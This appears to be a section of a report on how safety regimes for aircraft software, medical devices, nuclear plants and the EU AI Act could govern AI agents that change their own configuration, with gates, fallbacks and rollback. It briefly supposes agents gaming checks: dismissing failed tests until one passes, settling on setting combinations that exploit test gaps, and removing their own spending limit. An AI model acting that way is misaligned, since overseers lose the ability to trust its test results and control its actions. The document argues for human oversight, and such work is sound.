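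The UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways include two fallbacks (Guichard, 2020). The car first issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing down in a controlled way, normally to a stop. An agent could likewise ask a person to take over and start a prepared shutdown if nobody answers in time. It should not wait indefinitely, because its unfinished work may be blocking others.

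Withdrawing a faulty agent's credentials at once prevents further damage but may also prevent it from releasing a file that it has locked. One compromise, based on the timed version of Safe Stop 1, is for a separate program to stop new work, allow a short period for releasing locks and notifying dependents, and then withdraw the credentials whether or not the clean-up has finished. The separate program should do the clean-up itself where it can, since the agent may no longer be able to follow instructions.

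It is often simpler to avoid changing an agent in the middle of a task. When an update might be unsafe while a vehicle is being driven, the UN vehicle regulation requires the manufacturer to show how it will prevent driving during the update. Similarly, an agent can finish or hand over its current work before activating a new configuration. This protects that work from a failed activation, though a fault that appears later can still interrupt another task.

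A reviewer can test the fallback by interrupting the agent after every step and checking the dependent systems. The password task needs only a few such tests, plus some that interrupt the agent partway through a step or drop a server's reply. An agent that plans as it goes has no fixed list of steps to interrupt, so a gate could instead approve an action only if it leaves shared systems in a safe state or a person is ready to take over.

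## Safety rules that approve changes in advance

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants put much of their effort into deciding in advance whether a change may go ahead. All three allow some changes without new approval because those changes stay within limits the regulator has already accepted. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for AI systems. None of these rules exempts a change from approval merely because it can be undone.

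### Aircraft software and its settings

The industry body RTCA published DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard in a circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular is advice, so a manufacturer may use another method to show that its software meets the airworthiness rules. But if it chooses the circular's method, it must follow it in all applicable respects.

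When a manufacturer modifies approved software, its engineers carry out a change impact analysis. They work out what the change affects and which tests would show that the software still works as intended, then run those tests and summarise the results in the certification documents. In *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the FAA suggests starting from a named released version and listing every function that the change would switch on. It also suggests analysing configuration data, "especially when activating or deactivating functions", and parts of the design that the change affects but does not edit. These are best practices, which carry less weight than FAA guidance.

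Some settings can change with much less work. Many aircraft components read values from a file separate from the program, and DO-178C calls each such file or set of values a parameter data item. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the standard, explains the process in its informational paper *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020). One of its examples is an engine controller whose pressure sensor needs its own calibration table. A sensor error could make the engine flame out. There may be thousands of possible tables, too many to create in advance, so engineers fix the table's size and permitted range and test the program against those limits. The manufacturer later fills in the values for each unit and checks them in the acceptance test.

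A value within the permitted range can still be wrong, and the error could affect safety. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of flight control settings that depend on how a particular aircraft was assembled. The program rejects impossible values, but someone still has to check that the settings are right for each aircraft. Typically the supplier generates the settings file and the aircraft manufacturer is responsible for verifying it. An airline may modify a setting itself only if changing it does not adversely affect safety, operational capabilities, crew workload, the fixed software or any protection mechanism.

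Under the paper's advice on tools, if a tool fills in the values and nobody verifies them, engineers have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that its output can be trusted. If a second tool verifies the values, engineers have to qualify that one instead, under less demanding criteria. An agent that sets its own timeout is like the first tool. Qualifying a language model to that standard would be extremely hard, whereas a program that checks whether a number is between 10 and 90 is short enough to test thoroughly. The aviation approach therefore favours an independent gate.

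### Medical devices and the change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This suits devices that change rarely. But the National Law Review notes that AI software may need repeated adjustments, and that a separate application for each would be slow.

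A law passed in December 2022 also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes consistent with it need no further application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued that December, gives the FDA's non-binding advice on writing a plan. The current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts for a plan.

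The description of modifications lists the planned changes. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. The description should also state how often changes will occur, whether every device will receive the same ones, and whether software or a person will make them. The FDA will consider automatic changes, though it notes that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them but does not specify what these should be.

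The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on a new version, and the tests should compare the new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. Comparing it with the original guards against the gradual decline that Lonkar's fixed reference was meant to prevent. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for example because a data file was corrupt. An agent should not be allowed to make that judgement about its own change, since it could keep dismissing failures until a test passed.

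The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The combined effect matters because changes that each pass a gate can still do harm together, as seemed to happen in one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs.

Rollback appears only in an appendix of the 2024 edition, as one of many questions for manufacturers to consider. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell people if the results differ in a way that matters clinically. This second question addresses effects that a rollback leaves in place, such as a diagnosis that a doctor has already acted on.

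The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan can be. In one, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to improve its sensitivity and finds that the monitor can now also predict when a patient will become unstable. The plan did not include prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before offering that feature. In another, a planned update to ventilator software needs a new submission because the manufacturer could not use the reference standard named in its protocol. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, it generally cannot lawfully sell the device, and changing the plan usually requires FDA review.

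### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

US nuclear operators follow a binding rule, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition publishes it in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may change the plant or procedures described in its safety report without a licence amendment, provided the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

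- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed in the report
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an analysed malfunction in equipment important to safety
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make a new type of accident possible
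- make possible a malfunction of such equipment with a result that nobody has analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis

The operator must write an evaluation explaining why no amendment is needed, report its changes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least every 24 months, and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. The rule does not cover undoing a change. Whether the operator needs approval depends on whether the change meets any of the criteria, not on whether it can be reversed.

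The criterion on evaluation methods prevents an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation. The operator may alter part of its method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or adopt a different method that the regulator has approved for that purpose. A rule for agents could likewise require separate approval for the scoring method when an agent proposes both a new prompt and a new way to score prompts.

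The word "minimal" dates from a revision described in the Federal Register (1999). Before that, any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question" needed approval, which could include a very small increase in risk. Allowing small increases saves work, but they can add up. The current rule compares each change with the safety report as updated, including changes made since its last formal revision. Ten changes that each raised the frequency of an accident by 2% would together raise it by about 22%, though each might look minimal by itself. The FDA's comparison with the original device would be more likely to reveal this drift.

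### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its strictest technical duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

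Under Article 3, a change made after a system goes on sale or into service is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the original assessment.

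It is unclear whether an agent with fixed weights that rewrites its own prompts "continues to learn". This may matter little in practice, because the general definition already excludes foreseen changes that don't change the purpose. A provider would still have to decide how specifically it must describe a foreseen change, since a statement that the agent may "improve its instructions" gives an assessor almost nothing to examine.

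Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. One way providers can achieve this is through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able, where appropriate, to stop it in a safe state. Neither article requires providers to restore an earlier version.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

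### Keeping old configurations

Ordinary security standards are more explicit about rollback. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mandatory for federal agencies, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Its control CM-2 calls for a documented baseline configuration. For systems where a failure would do serious harm, it also calls for keeping earlier versions to support rollback, and the organisation chooses how many.

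Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need formal control, review each proposal for its effect on security and privacy, record the decision and keep the records. For higher-impact systems, the organisation must also test changes before completing them. Since the organisation chooses the types, it could exempt small adjustments to a timeout and send every new processing step to a reviewer.

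An operator may keep an old configuration and still be unable to restore it, because a model or tool it depends on may be gone. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. An adapted version could require operators to load an old configuration periodically and check that it still works.

### The timeout and the rate limiter

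Suppose engineers have tested a timeout at values from 10 to 90 seconds, and the agent proposes raising it from 30 to 60. It also proposes adding the rate limiter described earlier. The table shows what each regime would require if it covered a system that included the agent.

| Regime | Timeout from 30 to 60 seconds | New rate limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation (DO-178C) | Check of the new value, if the approved process lets values change after certification | Change impact analysis and new verification |
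| US medical devices | Tests in the authorised plan, if the plan includes this change | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| US nuclear plants | Written evaluation, if the safety analysis covers a 60-second delay | Licence amendment if it could cause a malfunction with an unanalysed result |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the provider planned for it | New assessment if it affects compliance |

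Whether a timeout change needs advance approval depends on more than the tested range. In aviation, if engineers filled in the file before certification and the authority approved those particular values, changing them requires an impact analysis, new verification and recertification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. In a nuclear plant, the timeout might control how long a program waits for a pressure reading before raising an alarm. The program might pass its tests with a 60-second wait even though the safety analysis assumes that operators hear the alarm after 30 seconds. The change could then make an accident's consequences worse. For a medical device, a timeout change with no significant effect on safety would not need a plan, and the manufacturer would just record it.

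Settings that are safe individually can also cause harm in combination. If the agent makes three attempts before giving up, raising the timeout to 60 seconds increases its longest wait from 90 seconds to 180. A program that abandons the request after two minutes would not receive an answer that arrived later, even though the timeout and the number of attempts were both within their tested ranges. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes an aircraft manufacturer that checks its settings for incompatible combinations as well as for range. A gate for agents should make both checks too.

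The rate limiter is harder to approve because it introduces behaviour that nobody has examined. In a hospital, it might drop alarms when many patients deteriorate at once. In a recruitment system, it might reject applications that arrive in a rush before the deadline. A reviewer would have to consider where the limiter sits in the chain, what it counts and what happens to the requests it blocks.

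Engineers could make the limiter easier to approve by building it in advance. They would place it after authentication, test the system with it on and off, and verify a range of caps. The agent would then only choose an option. The Forum for Aeronautical Software lists enabling and disabling functions as an ordinary use of parameter data. The engineers would also have to keep the dormant code compatible with the rest of the system. Knight Capital's flag switched on a function that had been unused for nine years.

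In this example, the change that is easier to approve is also easier to undo. EvoUndo's results followed the same pattern. Recovery was reliable for settings but almost always failed at first for processing steps. However, some changes that are easy to undo should still not be approved in advance. For example, an agent can remove its spending limit by editing one entry, which an operator can restore just as easily.

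### Four assumptions that agents may break

Advance approval works only if someone can describe the changes beforehand. That is feasible for a timeout, a choice between two tested models or an optional step. It is much harder for a prompt, because its possible wordings can't be specified as a range of values. Two instructions that differ by one word can produce very different behaviour, and testing both reveals little about a third. Many useful edits also respond to failures that nobody predicted. The agents in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment proposed 2,306 rules, and no plan could have listed them all. Advance approval could instead cover the limits around the prompt, such as Banerjee and colleagues' wrapper, which checks each answer regardless of how the prompt is worded.

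These rules also depend on a person or company answering for each change. The FDA can take action against a manufacturer, and the nuclear regulator against a licence holder. An agent has no licence to revoke, so a rule must name an operator who is responsible for its changes. That settles who is liable, but the operator could still sign a plan once and answer for thousands of edits that nobody has read or understood. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where humans had set the goal and submitted the work, people were already reviewing a smaller share of changes.

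Tests have to represent actual use. The FDA recommends test data from several sites that resemble the intended patients and settings, which is possible when a device has one defined purpose. A general agent may draft a contract and repair a database on the same day, and its tasks may change by the next month. An operator can narrow the problem by approving changes only for particular tasks. Repeated testing is also a problem because developers learn about the test data from the results. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, and an agent that proposes changes every day would use up fresh test cases far faster than a manufacturer that updates a device once a year.

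Agents most obviously violate the assumption that changes are infrequent. An agent that changed its configuration once an hour would make about 17,500 changes in the 24 months that a nuclear operator may wait between reports. The FDA allows for devices that adapt continuously, so frequent change doesn't rule out advance approval, but frequent change does require a limit on how much can change between reviews. For example, a gate could allow the agent 20 changes and then freeze the configuration until a person had examined their combined effect. This would also help operators find the cause of a fault, since they would have at most 20 recent changes to search.

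### Bounded changes or none

Bounded advance approval is meant to save human attention for the changes that need it. If a short program can reliably check that a timeout is within its limits and compatible with other settings, a reviewer adds little by reading every adjustment and can better spend the time on new processing steps and control code. Manufacturers already work this way with calibration tables, even though an error in one can stop an engine.

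The first argument for forbidding certified systems from modifying themselves is that engineers test a particular version, and their evidence becomes less relevant as the system changes. Limiting the range of each setting does not solve this, because the settings can combine in far more ways than engineers can test. Twenty settings with ten possible values each require only 200 tests if engineers vary one at a time, but there are 10²⁰ possible combinations. Most combinations may be harmless, but an agent searching for better results will not choose at random and may settle on one that exploits a gap in the tests.

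Some regulators have so far kept to fixed systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that are frozen at approval, though it could later extend the guidance to models that learn in operation. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts configuration data that manufacturers handle through an approved process. At its upper safety levels, IEC 61508 advises against software that reconfigures itself. The FDA is more open to automatic changes, but there may be few medical agents to which its policy applies. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical agents that improve through use as an aspiration rather than an established capability.

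The main objection to prohibition is that it delays repairs. If a supplier's service slows down on a Friday evening, an agent that is not allowed to raise its own timeout could keep failing until Monday. The delay may be more serious if the change would close a security hole. The agent can still be allowed to diagnose the fault, draft the change and prepare the tests, so that the repair waits only for a person to review and activate the result.

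A rough comparison shows when that delay is worth accepting. Let c be the cost of each hour without the repair, T the hours that review takes, p the chance that an unreviewed change does harm, and H the average cost of that harm. If review would catch the harmful changes, letting the agent act at once is better on average only when

c × T > p × H

Suppose the failing calls cost $50 an hour and review takes 20 hours, so waiting costs $1,000. If one timeout change in 100 causes $10,000 of damage, the expected harm is $100, so the agent should go ahead. If one new rate limiter in ten causes $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $5,000, so it should wait. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of p for real agents. Expected harm is also a poor basis for the decision when the worst case is a death or a bankruptcy.

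A verified rollback path reduces H by shortening the time a bad change stays active, but only if someone notices the fault and the harm builds up gradually. It helps little when a change could delete a database in nine seconds. A good fallback reduces c, because the system can keep doing part of its job while a person reviews the repair. An operator with both can reasonably let the agent make small, recoverable changes at once and hold the others for review.
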